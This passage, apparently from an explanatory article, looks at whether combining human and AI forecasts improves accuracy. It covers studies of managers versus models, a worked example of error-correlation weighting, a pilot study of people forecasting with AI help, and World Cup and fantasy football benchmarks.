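The best model ordered about 79% of pairs correctly, compared with 56% for the managers. When the researchers announced the study in May, Csaszar told Tech Times (2026), "If you include a human in the mix, performance decreases."

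The comparison with the best single model is a little unfair to every combination, because nobody knew beforehand which model would do best. Claude models, which do well on many other tests, finished near the bottom. But the average model had a correlation of 0.51, higher than the best investor's, so choosing the best model in hindsight doesn't explain the gap between AI and people.

The managers' result is also weaker evidence against groups than one might expect from 346 people. Each manager made only three comparisons, so each comparison received little more than one opinion on average, and the managers never talked to one another. They were also good at spotting the biggest successes. The five projects they ranked highest raised 85% as much as the actual top five, compared with 50% for the best investor's choices.

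### When a weaker forecaster improves an average

Csaszar and colleagues found that adding a weaker forecaster usually made the combined forecast worse. Whether this happens in other cases depends on how much weaker that forecaster is and whether the two tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose an AI and a group of employees both estimate how many days a project will take. Neither is biased towards high or low estimates. The AI's typical error is 10 days and the group's is 15. If *r* is the correlation between their errors, a simple average of the two estimates has a typical error of

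½ × √(10² + 15² + 2 × *r* × 10 × 15).

The more their errors coincide, the less they cancel out.

| Correlation of errors | Error of a simple average | Best weight for the group | Error with that weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 days | 31% | 8.3 days |
| 0.25 | 10.0 days | 25% | 9.2 days |
| 0.5 | 10.9 days | 14% | 9.8 days |
| 0.8 | 11.9 days | 0% | 10.0 days |

In this example, a simple average beats the AI alone only if the correlation is below 0.25. With the right weights, including the group improves the forecast at any correlation below about 0.67. At a correlation of 0.5, the forecast gets slightly better if the group has a seventh of the weight, but worse if it has half.

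Csaszar and colleagues gave the model and the investor equal weight, so their result doesn't rule out a benefit from giving the investor less weight. But choosing the weights would require a record of how well each had done on earlier forecasts.

The same trade-off appeared among the Metaculus bots. In the spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. Adding many more bots made the forecasts worse. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 because most of its members were much weaker than the top ten.

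### People who forecast with an AI beside them

Averaging finished forecasts leaves out any benefit from people and AI working together. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) studied people who could consult an AI before giving their own probabilities. This is the informing role, although some participants simply adopted the AI's forecast.

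Ming recruited students and other adults in Berkeley, California, and put 78 of them in teams of three. Twelve teams worked without AI and fourteen had access to one of four language models. Each team forecast 10 questions from a pool of 30 Polymarket questions about economics, international relations and business, and each member entered a personal forecast. Ming multiplied the Brier scores by 100. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 25.

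| Forecaster | People | Error score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| AI models alone, average | – | 5.5 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the AI to check a guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| Polymarket | – | 3.5 |

Ming calls the nine people in the second-to-last row "Cyborgs". They did better than any of the four models alone and almost as well as the market. They also scored much higher than the other AI users on tests of intellectual humility, curiosity and perspective-taking (considering other people's points of view). Among all AI users, those who scored higher on perspective-taking tended to have lower error (a correlation of −0.32), while general cognitive ability was almost unrelated to error.

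On average, though, people with an AI did only slightly better than those without one, and far worse than the models alone. Weighted by the number of people in each row, the error scores were 13.6 with an AI and 14.7 without. Nine people who used the AI to check a guess did worse than they would have by answering 50% every time.

Ming presents the study as a pilot, and the groups of nine are very small. Participants worked in teams of three, so the nine people in a group could have come from only a few teams and shared the same questions and conversations. Ming sorted people into styles afterward, based on how they had worked, so the study can't show that teaching someone to reason like a Cyborg would improve their forecasts.

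AI agents can also make forecasts alongside people. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes markets in which people and trained AI agents traded on whether scientific findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the work. The results suggest that well-designed mixes of people and agents can make such forecasts more reliable. So the AI's role and how people use it can matter as much as whether people are involved.

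### Why a point spread is different

A forecaster could find plenty of useful information about Ming's questions, on which Polymarket's error score was 3.5. On the NBA spreads, where prices were close to 50 cents, Polymarket would have scored about 25, no better than always answering 50%. Even an AI that is excellent at gathering public information may be unable to improve on a spread that already reflects it.

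The closest evidence comes from *WorldCup Arena* (2026), which tested AI models on the handicap market, football's version of a point spread, during the 2026 World Cup. The models were right between 52.9% and 58.7% of the time, while always backing the side that the betting line favoured would have been right 53.8% of the time. The best model got five more of the 104 matches right than that simple rule would have. The models mostly followed the betting line and agreed with one another far more often than they were right, so combining them didn't help much.

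The best AI predicted wins and draws about as accurately as the bookmakers. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.497 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's forecasts, made two hours before each match, and 0.498 for the bookmakers' final odds. These scores add up the squared errors for all three outcomes, so a forecast that gave each outcome a one-third chance would score 0.667. The model could consult outside information, possibly including the odds. Another benchmark of the same tournament, *AI World Cup 2026* (2026), found no clear relationship between how confident models were and how often they were right.

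Fans could still add something that the models and the betting line both leave out, perhaps a better sense of how long each player will be on the pitch. In *Fantasy football's AI managers close the gap* (2026), a Reuters analysis of the English Premier League's fantasy game, teams run on chatbots' advice averaged 499 points after eight rounds. The average human player had about the same, 502, but the top 1,000 people averaged about 75 more. A former champion said that models most often get playing time wrong, because of injuries, rotation and managers' decisions.

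If an NBA fan knew something of this kind, a surrogate agent could help by telling people who didn't. The contests between bots and professionals don't test this role, because nobody in them needs an AI to pass on what another person knows.
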